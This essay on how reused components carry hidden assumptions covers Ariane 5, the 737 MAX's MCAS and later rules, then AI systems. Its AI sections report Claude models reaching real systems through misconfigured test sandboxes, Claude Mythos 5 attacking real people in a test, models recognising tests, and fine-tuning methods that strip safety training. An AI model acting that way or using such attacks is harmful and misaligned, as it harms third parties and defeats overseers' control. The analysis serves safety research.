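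According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the EAIB responds to criticism of the crew by saying that they could not have recovered without an applicable procedure or appropriate training. The BEA replies that the crew did not follow the procedures they already had for a stall warning and unreliable airspeed. It also complains that the EAIB removed parts of the transcript that showed the first officer's difficulties, and linked to a document that did not contain the BEA's final comments.

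The evidence does not support ranking pilot performance above the design as a cause, although some people involved in the investigation did so, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The aircraft was still controllable when MCAS first activated, so it would almost certainly have survived without MCAS. Better handling would probably have saved it too, as the Lion Air crew showed on 28 October.

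Crew performance is also hard to separate from the design, because Boeing relied on it in arguing that the design was safe. None of the three crews that faced a false activation responded as Boeing had assumed, so individual error is an inadequate explanation.

The BEA's criticisms hold useful lessons about thrust and the autopilot even where MCAS cannot activate, because a false AOA reading can set off the stick shaker on any 737. John Lauber, a former NTSB member, similarly said in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that investigators should have done more to understand why the crew did not act effectively.

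| Cause removed | Would the aircraft have survived? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on one sensor | Almost certainly, both | The two AOA readings differed widely |
| Redesign of MCAS for low speeds | Almost certainly, both | The early version also needed a high g-force |
| Reuse of the old safety analysis | Possibly | Boeing looked at the hazard grades again and kept them |
| Pressure to avoid simulator training | Uncertain | Neither crew had practised a false activation |
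| Miscalibrated sensor | Lion Air almost certainly, Ethiopian no | The Ethiopian sensor worked until after lift-off |
| Shortcomings in crew performance | Probably, both | The crew of 28 October landed safely |

### The two cases compared

Avoiding reuse would probably have saved Ariane 5 and might have saved the two MAX aircraft. The next table lists the differences between the cases that led to these judgements.

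| | Ariane 5 Flight 501 | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers carried over | SRI software and the requirement to align after lift-off | Sensors, trim hardware, hazard grades and assumptions about pilots |
| Main assumption | BH stays within 16 bits while alignment runs | Pilots promptly recognise and correct a false activation |
| Was it written down? | In justification documents, but not as an operating limit in the specification | In Boeing's internal coordination sheets |
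| Who could see it? | The project partners, but hardly any outside reviewer | Boeing staff who looked outside the requirements database, but not the FAA's reviewer |
| What made it false? | A faster build-up of horizontal velocity | Repeated activations and several alerts at once, though the assumption already had little support |
| What backup existed? | A second SRI with the same software | The pilots, using the trim and cutout switches |

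The backup depended on the assumption in both cases. A BH overflow on one SRI meant an overflow on the other. On the MAX, the pilots were the backup, and the assumption was that this backup would work.

### The case for reuse

The usual alternatives to reuse are writing something new and changing what exists, and both carry risks. Nuseibeh warns that changing software can introduce as many errors as changes, so engineers on Ariane 5 had some reason to leave a working SRI alone.

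A flown design has also been tested in ways no laboratory can match. Le Lann, who prefers proofs, accepts that Ariane 4's launches removed faults from its design, and that this may give about as much confidence as proof, at a higher cost. He adds in his later note that Ariane 4 flew very successfully for more than ten years even though its software contained errors, which did not matter under the conditions in which it flew.

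Le Lann counts reuse among the main benefits of his own method. If engineers have proved that a design solves one problem, they can reuse it without a new proof for any problem that is no more demanding. Ariane 5's horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's, which made its problem more demanding, so the SRI did not meet this condition. He also questions the fear of changing the software. He argues that when programs are well separated, engineers can remove one without disturbing the others. If they could not safely switch off alignment at lift-off, he sees that as a sign of poor design.

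The two failures cannot show whether reused software is more or less reliable than new software, because accident reports do not include a count of the reused components that worked. As an invented example, suppose that 2 of 1,000 reused components and 1 of 100 new ones fail. Reused components would then account for twice as many failures, but each would be only a fifth as likely to fail.

A second invented example shows how much checking the new setting can reduce the risk of reuse. Suppose a new component has a 1% chance of containing a fatal fault. An old one, after years of service, has only a 0.1% chance, but there is a 2% chance that the new setting breaks one of its assumptions with fatal results. Unchecked reuse therefore has a risk of about 2.1%, roughly twice the risk of a new component. If engineers compare the assumptions with the new setting and catch nine out of ten mismatches,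 the risk falls to about 0.3%, which makes reuse the safer choice.

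## Which later changes to rockets, aircraft and rules deal with assumptions?

Engineers can deal with a doubtful assumption in four ways: remove the need for it, state it prominently, test it, or monitor it during operation. In the braking example, a vehicle maker could fit brakes that can stop the vehicle within 40 m from its new top speed, print the 20 m/s limit on the first page of the certificate, test the brakes on the new vehicle, or add an alarm that sounds above 20 m/s. The repairs to Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX used a mixture of these methods. The US aviation rules written since 2020 mostly require manufacturers to disclose their assumptions and test them.

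### The repairs to Ariane 5

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board made 14 recommendations in July 1996 and wanted most of the corrections in place before the next flight. The simplest recommendation was to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off, so that the conversion of BH cannot overflow in flight, however fast the rocket accelerates. The Board also recommended that no software function run during flight unless it is needed.

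The Board asked the project to limit the damage when a function needed in flight fails. It recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best-effort data, and that engineers consider confining an exception to the task in which it occurs. If exceptions had been confined this way on Flight 501, the SRI would have lost only the alignment task.

Sending best-effort data introduces another assumption, that a doubtful reading is more useful than none. This was true on Flight 501, because a rocket cannot steer without attitude data and the gyros were working. But the 737 MAX would have been safer if MCAS had ignored the faulty angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor and stayed off. Whether a faulty sensor should keep sending data depends on how other components use the data, which the designer of a reusable sensor may not know.

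Several of the Board's recommendations would make assumptions easier to see. The Board wanted a separate qualification review for each piece of equipment that contains software. The prime contractor would take part, and the review would make all restrictions on the equipment's use explicit. The Board also wanted specifications and test requirements to include trajectory data. Together, these changes would have shown the same reviewers both the SRI's limits and Ariane 5's flight path.

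The Board also asked engineers to give justification documents the same attention as code, and to find a better way of keeping the two consistent. It also wanted reviewers from outside the project to judge the substance of an argument instead of checking that someone had verified it. A reviewer who only confirmed that a justification existed for leaving BH unprotected would have missed that nobody had worked out how large BH could get.

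The Board reversed the project's 1992 decision to leave the real SRIs out of the simulations. It called for a test facility with as much real equipment as technically feasible, and for complete closed-loop simulations before every mission. Repeating the simulations matters because a mission with a new trajectory can make an old assumption false.

The recommendations do much less to ensure that assumptions are checked during flight. The Board asked for more telemetry when a component fails, so that investigators would depend less on finding the wreckage. This helps explain failures but doesn't prevent them. An alarm for a rising BH would have been little use on an uncrewed rocket unless the software could also respond to it.

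ESA's list of corrections included the changes to alignment and the shutdown rule. According to Le Lann, alignment was off after lift-off on the next two flights.

European space projects now have a common set of standards, ECSS, that covers reuse. The standard for software product assurance, ECSS-Q-ST-80C, requires a project to assess existing software against the project's functional, performance and quality requirements, and to record the results in a software reuse file. This assessment can miss anything those requirements leave out. For example, engineers comparing the SRI with its Ariane 5 specification would have learned nothing about BH, because the specification left out the trajectory.

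### The redesigned MCAS

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and approved a modified design in November 2020. It did not let Boeing approve any of the MCAS changes on its behalf. By August 2020, more than 40 FAA staff had spent over 60,000 hours on the review.

| MCAS and related systems as delivered | After the redesign | Effect on the assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS used one AOA sensor | MCAS compares both and stays off if they disagree | Watches for a false reading in flight |
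| MCAS could activate repeatedly | One activation each time the aircraft reaches a high AOA | Pilots no longer have to keep re-trimming |
| Each command had a limit, but the total did not | MCAS stops while pilots still have enough elevator movement to control pitch | Pilots no longer have to act before the column becomes unmanageable |
| A rare computer fault could move the stabilizer | The flight-control computers check each other's commands | Pilots no longer have to react quickly to this fault |
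| The AOA DISAGREE alert worked only with an optional AOA indicator | The alert works on every MAX | Makes a sensor fault visible to pilots |

Boeing set the disagreement threshold at 5.5 degrees with the flaps up. The sensors differed by far more than that on both accident flights, so the new MCAS would have stayed off.

Comparing the two sensors prevents false activations but makes MCAS switch off more often. In the earlier invented example, each sensor reads far too high once in 100,000 flight hours, so one or the other does so about once in 50,000 hours, and MCAS then switches off. The change is still worthwhile because Boeing had graded the loss of MCAS as minor, which allows it once in 1,000 hours.

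Comparing two sensors cannot detect an error if both are wrong by the same amount or if the error is smaller than the threshold. If MCAS activates falsely in these cases, the other changes limit it to one activation and leave the pilots able to control the aircraft.

Boeing and the FAA discovered the computer fault in the table when they reviewed an integrated safety assessment of MCAS. The fault was extremely unlikely, but it required pilots to act in time. The discovery supports the Joint Authorities Technical Review's argument that MCAS should have been assessed as a complete function from the start.

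Boeing and the FAA also dealt with the miscalibrated sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. The sensor's repair manual now includes a final independent check for errors introduced during the repair. Before an aircraft returned to service, its airline had to hold each sensor's vane at known angles and confirm the readings.

### What pilots still have to do

With the new design, pilots no longer have to stop MCAS within seconds. But a failed AOA sensor can still set off the stick shaker and make the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The safety argument still depends on the assumption that pilots will recognize the false stall warning, choose the right checklist and fly by the instruments that work.

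Boeing revised eight emergency and abnormal procedures and proposed new training to support this assumption. It is much weaker than the old one, because the stabilizer no longer moves against a crew that takes a minute to find the right checklist. It can still prove false, as it did on Air France flight 447, whose aircraft had no MCAS.

### What manufacturers have to disclose

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Its disclosure duties, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, apply even when the FAA has delegated certification work to the manufacturer. A company that holds or seeks an airliner's type certificate must give the FAA:

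- the design, purpose and failure modes of any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a safety-critical control function or changes the flight path or airspeed
- any failure that the company expects to be hazardous or catastrophic
- any handling problem that would break the regulations without software to correct it
- a safety assessment of those automatic systems, and of anything else whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic

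MCAS would qualify both as a system that acts without a command and as software that corrects a handling problem. The duty to report automatic systems is particularly useful because it applies however the manufacturer grades the hazard. Boeing had graded false activation in normal flight only as major, so a rule limited to hazardous and catastrophic failures would not have required Boeing to report it.

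Manufacturers must also report any later design or analysis change that would "materially alter" what they have submitted. Boeing's 2016 redesign of MCAS seems clearly material, but Boeing might have argued that its safety analysis had not changed, because it considered high speed the critical case. The FAA must therefore also check at several milestones whether a system has changed enough to count as novel or unusual, which gives its engineers a reason to look even if the manufacturer reports nothing.

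A manufacturer seeking to amend a certificate must list all known new systems and planned changes in a single document at the start. For the MAX, that document would at best have described the early version of MCAS, so the duty to report later changes matters more.

The FAA must ensure that the pilots' manuals describe each of these automatic systems and explain what to do if one malfunctions. This rule would have prevented Boeing from leaving MCAS out of the manuals. A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is far less than the price of an airliner.

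### Realistic pilots in safety assessments

Congress told the FAA to issue rules by the end of 2022 requiring manufacturers to use realistic pilot response times when they assess a significant change to an airliner (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). Manufacturers would have to give the FAA the data and assumptions behind each assessment. Boeing had kept this information in its coordination sheets.

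A manufacturer must also support its response times with test data, analysis or other technical evidence, in line with what human-factors experts generally accept. Operational evaluations must use airline pilots with a range of experience. The FAA may not delegate a safety assessment until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour. According to Elias, manufacturers may no longer offer airlines rebates or other financial incentives tied to how much training a new aircraft needs.

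The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024, separately changed the rules on safety assessments. It applies more consistent criteria across an aircraft's systems and concentrates on latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. For example, a backup pump might break, and a second failure could then cause a disaster. Manufacturers now have to limit the likelihood of such combinations of failures.

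This would have done little about MCAS. The stick shaker made the AOA failures on the accident flights obvious, and a single false reading was enough to trigger MCAS. The accompanying guidance, AC 25.1309-1B, is more relevant because it covers how manufacturers should identify and justify their assumptions. However, it responds to an NTSB recommendation about designs with new technology, and Boeing had not considered MCAS new.

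The rule also took a long time. An advisory group had recommended consistent criteria to the FAA in May 2010, and the European regulator had adopted them in January 2020.

### Progress on the NTSB's seven recommendations

In September 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA for seven changes, numbered A-19-10 to A-19-16. The table compares them with what Congress, the FAA and Boeing have done since.

| Number | What the NTSB asked for | Related action |
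|---|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Consider every alert when assuming a prompt pilot response on the MAX, and reduce the effect of wrong responses | Redesigned MCAS, revised procedures and training |
| A-19-11 | Do the same for all other US-certified airliners | Congress required realistic response times for significant changes to existing models |
| A-19-12 | Tell foreign regulators about A-19-11 | Congress told the FAA to share the results of an expert review of these assumptions |
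| A-19-13 | Develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots | Congress authorized $7.5 million a year for human-factors research in 2021–2023 |
| A-19-14 | Write those methods into regulations and guidance | Congress required evidence for assumed response times |
| A-19-15 | Set design standards for tools that help pilots diagnose failures | Congress required alerting systems that help pilots set priorities |
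| A-19-16 | Require those tools on airliners | The requirement covers new certificates, with an exemption for the MAX 7 and 10 |

Progress has been greatest on the MAX itself. The NTSB also asked for a review of other airliners, because their manufacturers may have made similar assumptions. But the requirement for realistic response times applies only when a manufacturer seeks approval for a change, so the original assumptions about an older aircraft can remain in place if nobody modifies it.

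The 2024 rule does not fill this gap. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, and none of the seven from 2019 is among them.

### The changed-product rule

Under the Changed Product Rule, Boeing did not have to reassess the AOA sensor, because MCAS did not affect it. Congress told the FAA to begin revising the rule by the end of 2022 and to ensure that changes are evaluated in the context of the whole aircraft.

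In April 2024, the FAA set up a committee to consider this, according to the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *CPR ARC Phase 2 Addendum* (2026). The committee was still producing recommendations in July 2026. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Charter* (2026) lists deciding whether a new rule is needed as part of the committee's task.

The FAA has published recommendations that it provide guidance, with practical examples, on identifying affected areas and checking that the list is complete. Such guidance could help if the examples include a sensor that hasn't changed but is now used in a more dangerous way. Otherwise, engineers could check the list carefully and still leave such a sensor out.

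In June 2026 the FAA also proposed to modernize its standards for airliners. The Department of Transportation calls the proposal "both deregulatory and relieving" and expects it to cut the cost and time of certification while maintaining or improving safety. One aim is to have fewer special conditions, the individual rules the FAA writes for novel features. That makes sense for features that have become common, as long as the new standards cover what the special conditions did.

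### The exemption for the MAX 7 and MAX 10

The 2020 Act was to bar the FAA, from December 2022, from certifying any airliner without a modern alerting system, which separates warnings from less urgent messages and helps pilots decide what to do first. Two MAX models, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10, were still uncertified when Congress waived the deadline for both that month, as Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10* reports.

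In return, Congress required the whole MAX fleet to have a synthetic AOA system, which provides a third source of AOA data, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* reports that Boeing has to pay for the upgrades. It calls the alerting systems that the two models were allowed to keep "antiquated".

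Adding a synthetic value as a third source improves on comparing two sensors, because the system can reject whichever value disagrees with the other two. This works only if the synthetic value does not rely on data that the faulty sensor has corrupted, such as the airspeed on its side of the cockpit.

Letting pilots silence warnings removes a distraction that all three crews faced in 2018 and 2019. It also introduces the assumption that pilots will silence a stall warning only when it is false.

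The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026 and the MAX 10 on 20 October. Under the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), every newly built MAX needs both improvements from one year after the MAX 10's approval, and every MAX in operation needs them from three years after it. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) gives the deadlines as October 2027 and October 2029. An airline can therefore fly an older MAX without a third AOA source until October 2029, more than ten years after the Ethiopian crash.

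Ryan calls the MAX 10 the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 Act. This is true only of the Act as Congress later amended it. The alerting requirement now applies only to aircraft whose manufacturers applied for certification on or after 27 December 2020, so it covers neither model.

A reasonable argument for the exemption is that pilots who move between MAX models will find similar alerts in each. Boeing used much the same argument to keep older alerts on the first MAX models. But similarity helps pilots only if the shared design is good enough, and the 2018 and 2019 flights gave strong reasons to doubt that.

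### Evidence that the changes work

The best evidence for the redesigned MCAS is that it no longer depends on the responses that failed on the accident flights. By August 2020, the FAA had also run about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's tests.

Years of safe flying could add only limited evidence that a design is safe enough. Being 95% confident that a type of crash happens less than once in a billion flight hours would take about 3 billion hours without one. A hypothetical fleet of 2,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 500 years to fly that long. A good record over a few years can show that a design is much safer than one that crashed twice in five months, but not that it meets the limit for catastrophic failures.

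It is harder to tell whether the new rules have improved certification. On the MAX 7, the FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and alerting. It also required changes to the flight-control software and the alerting system before approval. The FAA was much less closely involved with the original MCAS.

The timing of the MAX 10's safety assessments is less reassuring. Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) reported in July that certification flight tests were 100% complete and system safety assessments 32% complete. The FAA certified the aircraft about three months later. This recalls the Joint Authorities Technical Review's complaint that Boeing's hazard assessments came too late to shape the original design. The 32% may count only assessments with finished paperwork, and the analysis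 could then have influenced the design much earlier. If it measures the analysis itself, most of that work came after the flight tests, when design changes would have been slow and expensive.

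## What do AI components assume, and what happens when they are reused elsewhere?

Under the newer US aviation rules, manufacturers must disclose and justify what they assume about pilots. The safety evidence for an AI component also rests on assumptions, but these are harder to find because nobody wrote the component's behaviour line by line. Engineers train a model by adjusting its weights, which can number in the billions, until its outputs on a set of examples are good enough, and then test it on more examples. The model's good behaviour can come to depend on anything those examples have in common, whether or not anyone intended it.

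A developer who tests a model and judges it safe usually relies on four assumptions:

- The inputs in use will resemble those in training and testing.
- The surrounding system will match the one in the tests. This includes the model's instructions, the tools it can use and any filters on what goes in or comes out.
- Nobody will change the weights after the tests.
- People will notice errors in time to correct them.

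### A sepsis model in other hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that version 1 had fixed coefficients, so every hospital used the same formula even if its patients were different.

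Researchers usually evaluate such a model by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

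Michigan was not the only place where Epic's sepsis model fell short. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies with 922,754 cases and finds a result of 0.65. Almost all the variation between sites reflected real differences rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results at individual sites ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than coin-flipping, to 0.83. Some hospitals therefore got roughly the performance Epic had reported, but a hospital had to run its own test to know whether it was one of them.

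One possible reason is that version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so the model could score well on old records by relying on what the staff already suspected, but give little early warning on a ward.

Even if a model is just as accurate at a new hospital, a larger share of its alerts can also be false there because the disease is rarer. Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients (both figures are invented). If 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have sepsis, the model raises 60 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 40% of alerts are right. If only 20 of a second hospital's 1,000 patients have sepsis, it raises 12 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so 11% are right and nurses would soon have good reason to ignore them.

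Reuse doesn't always go this badly. The same meta-analysis covers Epic's model for predicting unplanned readmissions, which had an AUROC of 0.73 at Epic's own test site and 0.70 in five outside studies. However, there were significant concerns about bias in three of those studies.

Epic released version 2 of the sepsis model in November 2022. Hospitals train it on data from their own past patients. This replaces the assumption that every hospital's patients resemble those in Epic's training data with the weaker assumption that a hospital's future patients will resemble its past ones. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems.

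| Health system | AUROC | Visits with sepsis | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

These results are close to or better than Epic's own measurements of 0.83 to 0.86. Version 2 also beat version 1 at every site. Local training probably explains some of the improvement, but Epic also changed the type of model. All four health systems trained version 2 locally, so the study can't show how it would perform without local training.

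Even a small setting such as the alert threshold can contain an assumption. Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 to catch 60% of cases, and Emory at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more patients, even though the software was the same.

Epic also tells hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. This is a stated operating limit, which the specification for Ariane's SRI lacked. At Michigan, this limit excluded 30% of sepsis cases, so the 60% in the table applies only to the rest.

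Unlike the component on Ariane, this one can alter its own environment. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, which makes the alert look correct. The researchers think the effect was small, because sepsis rates stayed near historical levels and version 1 had already been raising alerts at all four systems.

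In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1.

### The same model in a different system

The weights determine only part of what a language model does. Developers also give it instructions, connect it to tools such as a web browser, and add filters that block dangerous requests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the AI company Anthropic offers the same underlying model as both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. If Fable 5.2 blocks a dangerous request in a test, Mythos 5.2 may not, because the test covered the model together with its safeguards.

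The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives an idea of how much an AI model can be used without a safeguard. Any safety argument that relied on those filters did not apply to those chats.

The barriers that isolate a test are also part of the surrounding system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. As a result, attacks that would have been harmless inside the simulation reached real targets.

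The broken assumption also took time to discover. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a batch of transcripts from tests with internet access, and in August 2026 the company found a fourth incident, from January, in that batch. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Another incident suggests that the models' own behaviour may also have been at fault, whereas with the SRI only the wiring was wrong. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds.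 It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Accurate information about the setting might therefore not have been enough to stop it. The investigators found similar results with other companies' models.

### Fine-tuning and lost safety training

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps to teach it about a company's products or a style of writing. Before releasing a language model, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can damage this safety training because it changes the same weights that store it.

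In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20 (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). Even fine-tuning on ordinary datasets with no harmful content weakened the safety training, though less.

Later work has confirmed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks seeking harmful answers succeeded more often after two small models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, were fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, on sentences labelled as positive or negative, and on computer code. Mixing harmful examples into the data weakened safety further.

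*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations that researchers have proposed. One is that safety training seems to act mainly on the first few words of a reply and on a small share of the weights. If a refusal depends largely on how the reply begins, thousands of examples in which the model answers straight away could plausibly weaken it, even if every question is about arithmetic. Another is that a model tends to revert towards the behaviour it learned in its original training, which used far more data.

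Checking new training data for harmful content is a weak safeguard. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier research in which He and colleagues selected harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in the model's internal representations, and found that training on them degraded safety. It also describes an attack that trains the model on harmless requests paired with replies that first refuse and then comply, which gets around defences that protect only the opening words of a reply.

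A company that fine-tunes a model and then cites the original developer's tests is reusing an old analysis for a changed component, as Boeing did with MCAS. Changes to a model are also harder to understand than changes to a program. An engineer can compare two versions of a program and find the altered lines, but fine-tuning may change a great many weights by tiny amounts, and an engineer can learn almost nothing from a list of those changes about which requests the model will now answer.

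The measurements on Llama-2 and Mistral, both released in 2023, do not show how much a current frontier model would lose. But developers still worry about fine-tuning. In a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage their users, Anthropic (2025) notes that even a little fine-tuning can significantly affect a model's alignment, meaning how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

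### How well do people catch an AI system's mistakes?

Boeing relied on pilots to deal with false MCAS activations. Organisations that use AI systems often rely on a human reviewer in the same way.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how well this works for programming. They asked 36 people to complete six Python tasks each with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. They told participants in advance that the checks covered only basic functions.

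Participants readily noticed faulty code when the checks failed, but they caught and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have been a poor way to find the bad code.

People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes fixing the defect, so it doesn't prove that slower reviews are better. Programming skill seemed to help. The six beginners caught 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers caught 57%, but these are small groups. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

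Expecting a problem also helped, at least for a while. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but the pattern is similar to that of the Lion Air crew, who trimmed against MCAS much faster once they knew it would act again.

Adding a second reviewer probably helps only to a limited extent because, like Ariane's second SRI, the second reviewer tends to fail on the same cases as the first. If each reviewer misses 61% of silent defects, both would miss about 37% if their misses were independent. They probably aren't, because some defects are harder to see than others. Participants caught the silent defect in one task 75% of the time and in another only 8%. Two reviewers of the harder task would both miss the defect about 85% of the time.

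In real scientific work, people also catch a minority of the errors, but they may catch different ones than AI agents do. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) covers three experiments in which a human worked with several AI agents. The human caught 12% of the errors made by one group of agents in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. Other agents caught many of the rest. The agents tended to diagnose problems from code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense.

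According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most controlled studies in this field use artificial checking tasks. Programmers who will be responsible for the code might check it more carefully than laboratory participants do. They might also check it less carefully, because two-thirds of the tasks in the Python experiment had a defect, whereas an agent that is nearly always right gives its users little reason to check.

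### When old test results stand for a new model

AI developers release new versions every few months and cannot repeat all their research on each one, so they have to decide which earlier results still count. Anthropic's pilot report, finished in October 2025, is unusually explicit about this. It argues that Claude Opus 4 poses very little risk of sabotage and lists 13 claims that the argument relies on, each with an example of what would cast doubt on it. The table gives five of these claims.

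| What the argument relies on | What would call it into doubt |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited the model for harmful goals and tendencies | A newly fine-tuned model goes into broad use |
| The model has no new abilities that could defeat the audit | Its reasoning is ahead of Opus 4 by at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace |
| Progress is gradual | Developers use at least five times as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as for the previous covered model |
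| Many people can see what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff have a meaningful view of its behaviour in a risky setting |
| Experts take part in critical safety work | The model does nearly all of it, and no expert routinely reviews the work in depth |

This is close to a written contract, which Boeing lacked when its safety assessment still described Revision C of MCAS.

Anthropic went through the list for three newer models. It decided that the argument covered Opus 4.1, after a lighter audit than Opus 4 had received. For six of the 13 claims, it recorded only that the new release changed nothing. It decided that the argument did not cover Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, because both recognised tests more often and Sonnet 4.5 also had additional capabilities. The list therefore helped to identify models that the argument did not cover, although Anthropic's safety policy did not yet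 depend on this pilot.

Two of the conditions look weak. Anthropic exempts a very small fine-tuning run from a new audit if the run uses less than 5% of the computing power used to fine-tune the audited model, and if Anthropic does not expect it to alter the model's alignment. The computing limit protects little by itself, because Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to undermine a model's safety training, so the exemption depends on Anthropic's expectation being right.

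The condition on gradual progress compares each model with the one before it, so three successive models could each use four times as much reinforcement learning as the last and stay under the fivefold limit, even though the third would use 64 times as much as the original. The condition on reasoning is better because it always compares the new model with Opus 4.

Anthropic has since moved to reports that cover all its models. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and treats the others more briefly. It still uses the behaviour of past models as evidence. According to the pilot report, this might be reasonable because earlier Claude models had behaved in use much as they had in tests and each new model resembled the last, so large surprises seemed unlikely.

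Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives several reasons to think that a new model has no severe hidden misalignment, including experience with earlier models and a fresh assessment of the new one. One limitation it lists is that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Any argument from earlier models rests on the assumption that this won't happen, which past experience can't fully support.

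The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour after the cybersecurity incidents. The company said its arguments probably still supported the old rating of "very low", but that it wanted the new rating to reflect the uncertainty.

Thresholds that compare one version with the next also leave much to judgement. Mowshowitz complains that when Anthropic decided that a modest measured rise in Mythos 5.2's biology abilities did not cross its next threshold, it did not make clear what higher number would have. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision and thinks most such decisions are good, but doubts that the method will reliably identify a model that does cross the threshold.

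### Where the comparison with Ariane and MCAS fails

The assumption that failed on Ariane 5 was that BH would stay within 16 bits while alignment ran. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within about 4 seconds. Both assumptions can be stated in one line, though Boeing's was hard to verify.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build AI agents to work in many settings without step-by-step instructions, so no one can list every sequence of actions or every possible failure in advance. If an agent takes 20 steps and has 10 options at each, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 3 million years.

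Requests in ordinary language are hard to test because there are so many of them and because no worst case covers the rest. The braking controller also faces endless combinations of speed and grip, but its supplier has to check only the worst permitted one. An AI component that handles a difficult request well may still behave badly with a simpler one, and it may answer the same request differently when the wording changes.

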